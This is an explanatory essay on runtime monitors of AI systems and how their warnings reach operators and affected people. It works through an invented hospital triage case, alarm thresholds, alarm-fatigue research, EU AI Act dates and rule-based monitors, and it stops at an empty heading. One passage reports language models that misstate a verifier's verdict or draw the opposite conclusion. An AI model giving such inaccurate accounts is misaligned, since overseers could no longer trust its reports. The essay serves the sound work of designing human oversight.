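# Explaining runtime warnings about AI systems to operators and affected people

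## Runtime warnings and the people who must act on them

A runtime monitor is a program, a rule or a second model that checks an AI system's inputs, internal states, outputs or actions while people are using the system. When the monitor detects a problem, or a simulation predicts one, a person can receive a message called a runtime warning. The recipient is often an operator, someone whose job is to watch or use the AI system and who can intervene in what it does. Affected people bear the consequences of the system's output but don't run the system, and they may never see the warning.

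An explanation here is information about why the monitor raised the warning, in a form that helps the recipient judge or act. It is faithful if it reports what actually produced the warning, so a plausible, persuasive explanation can still be unfaithful.

A warning about an AI system differs from an ordinary output of that system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring system that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100 percent fit. The hiring manager also has a tool that tracks audio quality and transcription errors. A score of 40 is an output about the applicant. A warning from the tool is about the AI, and it means the score may be low because the software transcribed the applicant badly. The manager is meant to use the score, but the warning is a reason to set it aside. If both appeared as red flags beside the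 applicant's name, a hurried manager could easily count the warning as a mark against the applicant.

### An invented case: the emergency department

The running example is the emergency department of an invented hospital, where a model ranks waiting patients by urgency, using their age, main complaint and vital signs such as pulse and oxygen level. Staff call patients roughly in that order. A monitor checks every record for missing or unusual inputs and sends warnings to the charge nurse, the senior nurse who runs the shift.

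A man arrives short of breath. Someone measures his oxygen level, but the reading never reaches his record. The model fills in a typical value and ranks him eleventh. If nobody intervenes, he may wait too long.

The model's output is the patient's rank, eleventh. The warning is "Oxygen reading missing, rank may be too low." The monitor fired because a field was empty, so an explanation that names the empty field is faithful. "This patient is sicker than his rank suggests" would be a guess, even if it turned out to be true, because nothing the monitor detected shows how sick he is.

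### What a monitor can detect

What a monitor checks limits what its warnings can mean. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort monitors into three types and apply the scheme to software that finds the runway in a camera image as an aircraft lands. The first type checks whether operating conditions, such as the weather, the light and the aircraft's position, are among those the system was designed for. The second looks for inputs unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs. The third checks the model's internal activity or outputs for signs that it is failing, such as an object that disappears from one video frame to the next.

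All three have counterparts in the emergency department. A child might arrive at a department whose model covers only adults. A record might combine vital signs that rarely occur together, or a patient might drop from third place to fifteenth even though nobody has entered new data. The invented monitor checks only the inputs, so it would catch the unusual record but probably miss the drop.

Drawing on earlier work by Guerin and colleagues, Dario and colleagues describe an unusual input as at best a rough proxy for a model error. A model can cope well with data unlike anything in its training set, and a warning from an input monitor is then a false alarm. A model can also fail on data that look ordinary, and if the monitor gives no warning, that is a miss. A warning that does point to a problem is a hit, and if there is no problem, the monitor is correct to give no warning.

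Whether a warning is correct or a false alarm depends on what counts as the problem. If the problem is a missing reading, the monitor in the example is almost never wrong. If the problem is that the model has ranked a patient too low, many of its warnings are false alarms, because many patients with an empty oxygen field are breathing normally and are ranked correctly. The nurse cares about the rank, so a hospital that reports only the monitor's accuracy at finding empty fields hasn't told her how often a warning means a patient is ranked too low.

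The share of warnings that are correct also depends on the base rate, which is how often the problem occurs among all the cases the monitor checks. If the model misranks very few patients, the monitor can give very few correct warnings, but it can raise a false alarm on any correctly ranked patient. Even a monitor that is rarely wrong about a single patient can then produce mostly false warnings, so the base rate matters a great deal in deciding which warnings should interrupt anyone.

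### From signal to action

A correct warning from the monitor helps the patient only if a person acts on it. Gaube and colleagues, whose framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its risks call for it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a correct warning that changes nothing does not make oversight effective.

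They also treat the human overseer as a detector, someone who gathers cues until the evidence justifies stepping in. The monitor and the overseer are therefore two detectors in a row. The charge nurse can miss a problem that the monitor detected, and she can raise a false alarm of her own by overriding a correct rank.

The framework sets five preconditions for a signal to lead to action. For monitoring, the information must be available, and the person must detect it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, the person must be able to act, and the action must be feasible. The warning about the oxygen reading can fail if any of these is not met.

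The first obstacle is availability, since cues may be hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. The monitor might write its results to a log that only the IT department reads, or it might run once an hour and report only after the period that mattered for the man has passed. A subtler obstacle is the distance between the fault and the harm. The fault arose at a measuring device and the harm would occur in the waiting room, so a message such as "device 7: synchronisation error" reaches the nurse but is useless to her. Somebody has to connect the device to the patient, preferably before the shift starts.

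She then has to notice the warning, a small yellow icon that appears on row eleven of a list while she is talking to an ambulance crew. People are more likely to miss a warning when the interface is poorly designed, the warning is displayed too briefly, or their attention lapses. Gaube and colleagues add that people are badly suited to long stretches of passive watching. Alerts that put urgent cases first can help, as can training in which cues matter.

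Even if she notices the warning, she may misinterpret it. She may take "missing input" to mean unfinished paperwork and leave it for the clerk, or she may conclude that the man is critically ill. Her interpretation depends on her experience and on how serious she thinks a mistake would be. A nurse who has checked nine such warnings and found nothing is likely to take the tenth less seriously. An explanation is most useful at this point. A good one would identify the missing reading and make clear that the model replaced it with a typical value, which could hide a low one. The framework recommends explanatory tools for this step, along with clear standards for what counts as a problem and feedback on how past cases turned out. But it cautions that explanations and transparency did not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention in earlier research.

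A nurse who understands the warning may still be unable to act on it. In the framework, capability includes authority, skill, willingness, a correct picture of the situation and coordination with colleagues. The hospital might send her the warnings but allow only a physician to change the list. Or she and a second nurse might both receive the warning and each assume the other has dealt with it. When the researchers documented the hiring system with their own template, they found a risk of this diffusion of responsibility between two designated overseers. They also warn that giving overseers responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control and can make them scapegoats.

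Finally, the action has to be feasible at that moment. Every oxygen sensor may be in use. The software's only control may switch off the ranking for all thirty patients, and she would have good reason not to use it over one empty field. Feasibility also depends on how much effort the action takes and how often it is needed. She may have time for a two-minute check once an hour, but she can't do one forty times an hour.

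If nothing fails, she measures the man's oxygen level again and enters it, the model produces a new rank, and the warning clears. Gaube and colleagues model oversight as such a loop, in which people monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor again because the intervention has changed the situation.

The nurse's task in the loop can be easier or harder. The easiest form is a handover, where she ranks this one patient herself because the model lacks information it needs. Error detection is harder because she must judge whether eleventh place is wrong. Harder still is what the researchers call synergy, where she overrides the model when it errs and leaves it alone when it is right, ideally so that the two together outperform either alone. A warning about a missing input probably suits the handover best, because it gives her a reason to stop relying on the rank but very little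 help in working out the correct one.

The framework synthesizes research from several fields. Its developers tried it out by documenting four uses of AI (hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis) and found gaps in the oversight arrangements, but they did not measure whether meeting the five preconditions reduces harm. Meeting one precondition does not fix the others, so clearer wording does not help a nurse who is not allowed to change the list. It therefore makes sense for designers to establish first what the recipient of a warning can do, because that determines what she needs to know.

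### What EU law requires, and from when

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers many of the same points for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

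None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, starts the high-risk rules on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI systems that fall under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the postponement.

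It is not certain which date would apply to the invented hospital. Annex III lists emergency patient triage, which suggests December 2027. But *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes draft guidance under which triage systems may also qualify as medical devices. If such a device needs approval from an independent assessor, the 2028 date applies instead. A system already on the market before the date the rules start to apply to it is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

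### What each recipient needs from the same warning

The charge nurse is one of several recipients. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers according to what people can see and change. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks across many cases and changes the system or the way people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. These layers are roles, and one person can hold more than one. For example, the nurse uses the ranking to run her shift and oversees it when a warning arrives.

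They illustrate the division with an example from radiology, an AI tool that flags suspected bleeding on head scans. The reporting radiologist sees the tool's output next to the scan and can override it immediately. Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers review changes in alert rates, clusters of disagreement between tool and radiologist, and incident reports. They do this weekly or monthly, or after an incident, and can restrict or suspend the tool. Regulators and compliance officers work from audit findings and reports of harm, and can order retraining or withdraw certification.

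People in one layer can miss a problem that is obvious to people in another. If one faulty device drops five oxygen readings a day, spread over three shifts, each charge nurse sees one or two odd cases and fixes them. Only someone who reads the accumulated warnings will find the device, and that person also needs to know how the nurses responded to tell which warnings were correct. Totals can hide the errors that matter clinically, so the individual cases have to stay retrievable. Information should also travel downwards. In the hiring example, technicians who find a fault across a group of applicants can warn the hiring manager and stop the scoring altogether.

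For the missing oxygen reading, the needs divide roughly as follows.

| Recipient | What this person can do | What this person needs from the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Charge nurse | Measure again, move the patient up, disregard the rank | Which patient, which reading, why the rank is doubtful, and all of it within minutes |
| Developer or safety team | Repair the data feed, change how the model handles gaps, suspend the ranking | Counts by device and shift, the nurses' responses, the ranks after correction |
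| Compliance officer | Demand evidence, order changes, restrict use | A dated record of the warning, the response and any harm, set against the approved use |
| Patient | Speak up, ask for another look, complain | A plain statement that his place in the queue may rest on incomplete information, and whom to tell |

Patients fit the framework least well. In the radiology example they have no oversight role, although their negligence claims are among the signals that reach the compliance layer. In insulin delivery, by contrast, the person with diabetes is usually both the affected person and the real-time overseer, because she receives the alarms, compares them with how she feels, and can switch the automation off.

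The man in the waiting room has evidence of the same sort. He knows that he is short of breath, and he may well remember someone clipping a sensor to his finger. But he has no screen, no controls and no reason to think that his oxygen level is missing from a record he has never seen. Even a generous legal right to complain would be of little use to him this afternoon unless somebody told him about the problem.

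## Deciding which warnings should interrupt a person

A monitor usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the score becomes a warning. Lowering the threshold catches more of the model's errors but also causes more false alarms. In the emergency department, this choice affects whether the charge nurse gets a warning about the man with the missing oxygen reading, and how many false alarms she has already checked that day.

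### What a threshold does to the warnings

Suppose the department sees 10,000 patients a month and the model ranks 50 of them seriously too low, a base rate of 0.5 percent. At a low threshold, the monitor detects 90 percent of the under-ranked patients and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of the other 9,950. That makes 45 correct warnings and 199 false ones, so only about 18 percent of the warnings point to a real problem. This share is the positive predictive value. With base rate b, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the general formula is:

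positive predictive value = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a higher threshold cuts the detection rate to 60 percent and the false-alarm rate to 0.2 percent. The monitor then gives 30 correct warnings and 20 false ones, so 60 percent of its warnings are correct. Another 194 signals pass the low threshold but not the high one, and 15 of them concern patients who are ranked too low. The other five under-ranked patients fall below both thresholds.

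| | Low threshold | High threshold | Signals between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-ranked patients detected | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| False alarms | 199 | 20 | 179 |
| Total | 244 | 50 | 194 |
| Share that are correct | 18% | 60% | 8% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. At the low threshold, the monitor classifies 98 percent of patients correctly, but a monitor that never gave a warning would classify 99.5 percent correctly.

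### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Whether to use the low threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Interrupting the nurse for the 194 weaker signals catches 15 more patients but adds 179 false alarms, or about 12 for each additional patient. If the hospital thinks a missed patient is worse than 12 needless checks, the weaker signals should interrupt the nurse. The average across all 244 warnings, 4.4 false alarms per patient caught, is misleading here because it includes the 30 patients whom the high threshold would have caught anyway.

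In work on computer security, Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, use a standard formula for the threshold that balances these costs. It assumes that the scores of harmless cases and of real problems follow two bell curves of equal width:

threshold = (m₀ + m₁)/2 + s²/(m₁ − m₀) × ln[(F × H)/(M × P)]

m₀ and m₁ are the average scores of harmless cases and real problems, and s is the standard deviation of each curve. F and M are the harm done by a false alarm and by a miss, and H and P are the shares of harmless cases and problems. When a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful and problems are as common as harmless cases, the logarithm is zero and the threshold lies halfway between the averages. In the emergency department there are 199 correctly ranked patients for every under-ranked one, so the threshold belongs at the halfway point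 only if a miss is 199 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is less harmful than that, the threshold should be stricter.

Reviewers' attention also limits how many warnings can interrupt them. Aljumaily and colleagues add a penalty for every alert a person reviews and cap alerts at the number reviewers can handle, which raises the threshold until the cap is met. If each check takes the nurse two minutes, the low threshold takes about eight hours of nursing time a month and the high one less than two. Either total looks manageable over a month, but warnings don't arrive evenly. They probably bunch on busy evenings, and one faulty sensor could produce a week's worth in an hour.

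Many people would still choose the low threshold on these figures, since eight hours of checking is little work for 15 more patients. But the calculation includes only the two minutes of work lost to each false alarm, and a false alarm can also change how the nurse treats the next warning.

### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting on a warning, and reliance is treating the absence of a warning as a sign that no action is needed. A nurse complies when she checks the patient named in a warning, and she relies on the monitor when she gets on with other work because no warning has appeared. In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance, and misses reduce only reliance.

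Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a drifting target while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of the 80 test trials. One group had no help, one had a spoken alert that was always right, and two had alerts that were right in 60 percent of trials. One of these less reliable alerts caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

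Misses had roughly the effect the theory predicts. Students with the miss-prone alert kept checking the gauge themselves, and their tracking got worse. But when the alert sounded, they reacted in about 0.4 seconds, as fast as students with the perfect alert.

False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Students whose alert was prone to false alarms took 1.7 seconds to react to a correct alert, while students with no aid took 0.9 seconds to report the same kind of failure. The false-alarm group was also worse than the unaided group at telling failures from normal readings. Their alert never missed a failure, so they had no need to check the gauge while it was silent. Yet they tracked the target worse than the perfect-alert group during those periods, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues think this may be because false alarms are more noticeable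 than misses, so people come to see the whole system as unreliable.

Researchers call the loss of compliance the cry-wolf effect. Alarm fatigue is the wider problem of staff who stop responding to frequent, mostly useless alarms. It differs from habituation, which can dull attention even to correct messages and is a particular problem with approval prompts for AI agents.

The evidence that false alarms are worse than misses is mixed. Each group in the Dixon experiment had only eight students, and one of the researchers later came to view false alarms more favourably. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, studied alerts about conflicts between aircraft and found that miss-prone alerts hurt performance, while a system with four false alarms for every miss improved it. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection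 in automatic train operation*, points out that most studies in which false alarms did more harm used difficult detection tasks. An earlier comparison found that misses and false alarms affected trust similarly when the mistakes were easy to see.

The charge nurse is probably more like the students in the Dixon experiment. She discovers a false alarm as soon as she measures the patient's oxygen, but she may never learn about a miss, because the patient just waits longer than he should.

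Müller's own experiments suggest another source of mistrust. Participants rated a simulated AI system that highlighted people near railway tracks. She told them that the system could only detect people, not judge danger, yet their ratings depended most on where the people stood relative to the tracks. A nurse might likewise judge the monitor by whether the patient turned out to be ill, even if it only detects empty fields.

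Wickens and Dixon estimated in a 2007 review of 20 studies that an aid becomes worse than no aid when its reliability falls below about 70 percent. A hospital can't apply that figure directly to the triage monitor. Reliability in such studies usually means the share of all cases the aid judges correctly, including those where it rightly gives no warning, and experimenters tend to make problems common. At the low threshold, the triage monitor judges 98 percent of cases correctly, but four out of five of its warnings are still wrong.

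For rare problems, the positive predictive value is more informative. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk report in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014) that operators tend to respond slowly to alarms, or ignore them, when fewer than half are correct. The low threshold, with 18 percent of alarms correct, is far below that level, and the high threshold, with 60 percent correct, is a little above it.

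In a series of experiments from 2014, Manzey and colleagues found that the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore alarms after too many false ones, was much weaker when participants could check the data behind an alarm. But participants went back to ignoring alarms when their other work became heavier. An emergency department can expect both lighter and heavier workloads, sometimes within the same hour.

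### Alarms with more than one level

One compromise is a likelihood alarm, which shows how strong each signal is by using at least two levels of warning, such as red for a probable problem and yellow for a possible one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the idea in 1988. They tested it on only six students, over thousands of trials, and it worked better than an ordinary alarm only when the students' other task was difficult.

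Wiczorek and colleagues ran a larger test with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while an automatic system checked 100 containers, of which 30 were faulty. After each check, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, based only on the system's result. All three versions of the alarm distinguished faulty containers from sound ones equally well, and each flagged 68 containers. They differed only in how many levels they used. The students practised first and learned how often each level was correct.

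| Version | Warning level | Share correct | Warnings acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

The extra levels did not significantly change how often the students responded overall, but the students made fewer unnecessary repairs. They did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers, because they ignored about as many real warnings with two levels as with one. The table shows that with one level, they ignored 30 warnings, of which about 13 would have been real. With two levels, they ignored 40 yellow warnings, but a smaller share of those were correct, so about 12 would have been real.

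An earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey showed a similar pattern. Participants responded to about 70 percent of single-level alarms. With two levels, they responded to 99 percent of red alarms and 31 percent of yellow warnings, so they ignored more warnings in total but chose better ones to ignore.

Part of the benefit may also have come from students ignoring yellow warnings. Those with three levels acted on most amber warnings and almost no yellow ones, as if yellow meant that all was well. Wiczorek and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well. In a 2017 study by Fletcher and colleagues, a likelihood display changed where people looked and how readily they reported a target in a simulated search for submarines, but it did not make them better at telling targets from other objects.

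In the Wiczorek experiment, a missed fault cost a student exactly as much as an unnecessary repair, so it made sense to ignore a warning that was probably wrong. In the emergency department, a miss is far worse than a false alarm, but the nurse, who is just as busy, may respond as the students did. Only 8 percent of the 194 weaker signals are correct. The yellow warnings in the experiment were correct more than twice as often, and students acted on them only once in 34 times. If the hospital showed the weaker signals as yellow icons during the shift, the nurse would probably miss most of the 15 patients among them. A better plan is to keep these signals out of the live display and have somebody read them at set times.

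### Four routes for a signal

When the monitor produces a signal, the software can block or change something automatically, interrupt a person, put the signal on a list for later review, or only log it.

Automatic action is appropriate when waiting for a person is dangerous and the action is easy to undo. The triage software could keep any patient without an oxygen reading near the top of the list, unranked, until someone takes the reading. This works even if nobody notices a warning. But false alarms also trigger the action, and each patient the software wrongly moves up pushes others down.

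Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this trade-off for a security team. The simulated analysts confirmed 90 percent of the real attacks they reviewed and mistakenly accepted 5 percent of the false alarms, and the software acted on any alert they didn't review. When the share of alerts under review rose from 12 to 100 percent, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6 to 0.7 percent. Detection also fell, from 97.1 to 88.5 percent, because the analysts dismissed some real attacks. The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that automatic action never fails and that analysts pick alerts at random. The simulation still illustrates how adding human review to an automatic safeguard can reduce the number of real problems stopped.

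A signal should interrupt a person if it is fairly likely to be right, needs judgment and can't wait. In the example, the 50 signals above the high threshold, fewer than two a day, meet these conditions. The 194 weaker ones, six or seven a day, go on the review list. Someone still has to read that list before the next morning, because a patient ranked too low is in the waiting room now. A second nurse might read it every hour. A weekly reading by the safety team would help the team find faulty devices but wouldn't help the patients concerned.

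The log takes everything else. Nobody reads it routinely, but investigators will need it if a patient comes to harm without a warning.

### What industry requires of an alarm

Whether a warning interrupts someone should depend on more than its score. Chemical plants and refineries have struggled with too many alarms for decades, and their main standard, ISA-18.2, starts from what the operator can do. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as a sound or visible sign that alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response." By this definition, a message that requires no action, or none soon, is not an alarm.

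Plants apply the definition in a process called rationalization. *Alarm management questions that everyone asks* (Dunn and Sands, 2020) describes how a team reviews every proposed alarm, removes those that don't qualify, and records the threshold and priority of each one that remains, along with what the operator should do, how long the operator has, and what happens if nobody responds. The international standard IEC 62682 describes an almost identical process. Neither document covers AI models in hospitals, but the same questions are easy to apply there. "Oxygen reading missing, rank may be too low" qualifies as an alarm, because the nurse can measure again within minutes and the patient may deteriorate if she doesn't. "This week's patients are older than the training data" belongs in the developers' log instead, because the nurse can do nothing about it during her shift.

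The process can also remove critical alarms. Dunn and Sands, who co-chair the committee behind the standard, recall a well-known contractor that did this, which led to reportable incidents.

The industry also limits how often alarms should occur. ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status* mentions a target of no more than one or two alarms every ten minutes and adds that a low count is not enough if the alarms are poor. At the chemical plant it describes, operators ignored up to four screen pages of stale alarms and had trouble noticing new ones. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics* defines an alarm flood as a higher alarm rate than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The triage monitor alone would stay far below these limits, but the charge nurse also hears heart monitors, call bells and telephones. The hospital should count all of these before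 it adds another alarm.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested whether such filtering helps. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to handle three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed data from 87. One group saw every alarm, and a second had non-critical alarms filtered out. A third had the filtering and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both plus AI support that detected faults early and suggested steps to fix them.

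Filtering reduced errors only in the third scenario, where an overheating reactor set off a flood of alarms. In the two quieter scenarios, error rates were about the same with and without it. By contrast, the AI support led to faster reactions and recoveries in the quieter scenarios but did not significantly improve errors or outcomes in the flood. The result for filtering is only moderately strong, because it comes from one of about thirty comparisons between the first two groups. Still, it suggests that a hospital should test its alarms on its worst evening, because a quiet one may show no benefit from filtering.

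### Ranking the review list

A list for later review doesn't need a fixed threshold. The software can rank the signals, and the reviewer can start at the top and stop when time runs out or the entries are no longer interesting.

*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes this change at Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that checks up to five million public health data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. Delphi first tried alerts for values that differed too much from recent ones, which produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. The thresholds needed constant adjustment. When a day's alerts were uninteresting, reviewers couldn't tell whether nothing was happening or the thresholds were badly set. Grouping the alerts hid important ones. The reviewers stopped using the alerts and went back to searching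 the data by hand, guided partly by the news, and they missed events in smaller regions.

The new system scores each data point by how far it differs from what the reviewers would expect, ranks the results, and shows related regions and measures alongside each entry. Over three months of daily use, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as before and found up to 49 in a session, compared with one or two previously.

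The "before" figure is for searching by hand, so the comparison makes the improvement sound more impressive than it is. Compared with a plain ranked list that Delphi had tried for 30 weeks, the improvement was about fivefold, so much of the gain seems to come from ranking and the rest from the better display. Only three people reviewed the data, and the study did not measure how many important events they still missed.

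Ranking would suit the 194 weaker signals in the emergency department. If the second nurse has time for only three of the six or seven signals that come in each day, she should see the three patients most likely to come to harm. But the software still needs a threshold for interrupting the charge nurse, because some patient is always at the top of the list, even on a day when the model has made no mistakes.

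### Adjusting the threshold after launch

The right threshold changes over time. ISA warns that even a good alarm system can deteriorate as sensors and conditions change, and its standard requires plants to keep measuring performance. AI systems need this for another reason too: improving the model lowers the share of the monitor's warnings that are correct. Suppose the developers improve the triage model until it seriously under-ranks only 10 patients a month instead of 50, and leave the monitor and its high threshold unchanged. The monitor now gives six correct warnings and still about 20 false ones, so the share that are correct drops from 60 to 23 percent.

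The nurses' responses will show that drop if the software records what they found. Misses are harder to count. In the original example, only five under-ranked patients a month fall below both thresholds, among nearly 9,800 who trigger no signal, so a random check of a few hundred records would probably find none of them. The hospital would do better to identify patients who deteriorated while waiting and check what the monitor had recorded about them.

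## Turning a monitor's result into an explanation

Once the hospital decides that a signal should interrupt the charge nurse, the software has to give her a reason, and the reasons it can give depend on how the monitor works. A monitor that checks rules can report the rule and the facts that broke it. A statistical monitor produces only a score, so designers have to add the reason. A language model used as a monitor writes its own reasons, but they may have little to do with how it reached its verdict.

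### Rule monitors

A rule monitor compares a record of events with a rule that people wrote in advance. Luvini, Longo and colleagues built one for the radio messages between controllers and pilots (*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, 2026). Speech-recognition software transcribes each message, and a language model turns the transcript into a standard fact, such as "controller tells flight AZA545 to descend". The software adds the aircraft's movements from its broadcast signals and puts everything in chronological order.

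Pilots must repeat safety-related instructions back to the controller, which is called a readback. The monitor allows 30 seconds for it. In one example, the crew of AZA545 replies after eight seconds, which meets the obligation. Until the readback arrives or the time runs out, the verdict is inconclusive and the monitor reports "not yet violated". If 30 seconds pass without a readback, the verdict is false, meaning that the crew has broken the rule.

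The monitor can return a verdict of true only once the recording ends. The rule covers every instruction to the flight, so even after a correct readback, the crew could still fail to repeat a later instruction. During a shift, a monitor of this kind can therefore detect a violation but can't rule out future ones.

Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, describe the inconclusive result as the absence of a verdict, because events so far don't settle the question. For some rules, a monitor can never reach one of the two verdicts. If the rule is that a bad state never occurs, a single bad state refutes it, but no amount of watching can confirm it. If the rule is that a good state eventually occurs, watching can confirm it but never refute it. A monitor with the rule "someone eventually measures the patient's oxygen" could therefore never warn about the man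 in the waiting room, however long he sat there.

A deadline solves this, but somebody has to choose it. The aviation documents that Luvini and colleagues used set almost no deadlines, so the 30 seconds is an operational choice. If the hospital chose a limit itself, the explanation shouldn't present it as official.

When a rule is violated, the air traffic monitor also returns the time of the event that caused the violation and the facts that held then. One test used a reconstruction of the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen, in which 71 people died. At 21:34:56 one aircraft's collision-avoidance system advised the crew to climb, while the controller's standing instruction was to descend. The system's advice takes priority. Five seconds later the aircraft was still descending, and the monitor reported a violation, 31 seconds before the collision. A controller shown the advice, its time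 and the continued descent could see what was wrong without having to work it out from a message that read only "Rule violated".

A monitor can detect a fault some time after it occurs. In a reconstruction of a 2006 accident in Kentucky, the monitor registered an aircraft on the wrong runway 36 seconds after it crossed the line where it should have stopped. A warning should give both times if they are available.

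Rule monitors' errors mostly come from the facts they apply the rules to. Luvini and colleagues tested the logic on 1,495 artificial situations with known answers, and it was right every time. They then ran the whole system on three hours of real traffic containing 12 violations. The best version detected 11 of them, and 79 percent of its reports were correct. With the same rules but a smaller language model, which was fast enough for live use, the system detected eight, and only 57 percent of its reports were correct.

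An explanation from such a monitor can therefore be faithful to what the monitor computed and still be wrong. "No readback within 30 seconds" is wrong if the crew did reply and the software misrecognized the reply. The software also discards messages it can't interpret, and a permission the controller gave before the recording began looks like a missing one. "No readback recorded" is safer wording. Similarly, for the man in the emergency department, "no oxygen reading in the record" is true, but "nobody has measured his oxygen" would be false because someone did measure it.

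### How badly a rule failed, and when

If a rule concerns a number, the monitor can also report by how much it failed. Zhang, An and colleagues (2023), in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, explain the usual measure, called robustness. For the rule "distance always above 5 metres", it is:

robustness = the smallest value, over time, of (distance − 5)

Readings of 8, 6.5 and 4.6 metres give margins of 3, 1.5 and −0.4, so the robustness is −0.4. The sign shows whether the readings satisfy the rule (positive) or violate it (negative), and the size shows by how much. Here the vehicle came 0.4 metres too close.

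A live monitor has no access to future readings, so it calculates the best robustness still possible. That figure can only fall, which makes it a poor measure of the current situation. Suppose the next two readings are 7 and 4.8 metres. The vehicle moves back to a safe distance and then comes too close again, but the monitor shows −0.4 throughout because neither reading is worse than the one that produced that figure.

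Zhang and colleagues propose causation monitors, which check whether each new reading contributes to a violation.

| Distance (metres) | Margin at that moment | Worst margin so far | Contributes to a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 6.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 4.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | Yes |
| 7 | 2 | −0.4 | No |
| 4.8 | −0.2 | −0.4 | Yes |

The last column separates the two violations, so a warning can state when each one started and ended. A more detailed version of the causation monitor also reports how far each reading is from causing a violation, which for this simple rule is the margin in the second column. In the researchers' experiments, the causation monitors did not take much longer to run than existing ones.

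The method also helps with rules that have several parts. If every patient must have both a normal pulse and a normal temperature, a causation monitor identifies which part of the rule failed. The robustness of the combined rule is the smaller of the two margins, so calculating it means comparing beats per minute with degrees as if they were the same unit. It is more useful to tell the nurse which part failed and what its actual value was.

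Here, "cause" means only the readings that made the rule false, not the reason the vehicle got too close or a patient's pulse is high.

### Turning a log into a sentence

Some violations make sense only after a long series of events. Pace and Rosner (2014), in *Explaining Violation Traces with Finite State Natural Language Generation Models*, worked through a login system in which three failed attempts in a row should block the user. They first replaced each of the 26 events in their log with a stock sentence, which made the text dull. Then they grouped the sentences into sessions, merged those that shared a subject, and summarized familiar patterns. The final version has two sentences. In the first, the user logs in several times with occasional failures and then fails three times in a row. In the second, the user makes another request, which the system should not have allowed.

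The summary leaves out which files the user read and changed. That doesn't matter for the login rule, but a fraud investigator might want to know, so the full log should remain available. The people who write the rules also choose the patterns, and the same log always produces the same text. Pace and Rosner called the work exploratory and did not test the summaries on readers.

A language model could write smoother summaries of more varied logs, but it might change the result. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) examines language models that restate a yes-or-no verdict from a formal verification program. A model may misstate the verdict and draw a conclusion that matches the misstatement. Or it may repeat the verdict correctly and draw the opposite conclusion, as in "The oxygen reading is missing, so the rank is reliable." Software misses this second error if it only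 compares the stated verdict with the original, and it misses the first if it only checks whether the text is consistent with itself. Comparing the conclusion with the original verdict catches both. If a monitor has only a dozen possible warnings, writing a template for each is probably simpler.

Suppose the hospital requires an oxygen reading within ten minutes of arrival for anyone with breathing trouble, and the man arrived at 14:02. The rule monitor's warning could read: "An oxygen reading was due by 14:12, but none is in the record. Rank 11 is based on an assumed typical value and may be too low."

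### Statistical monitors

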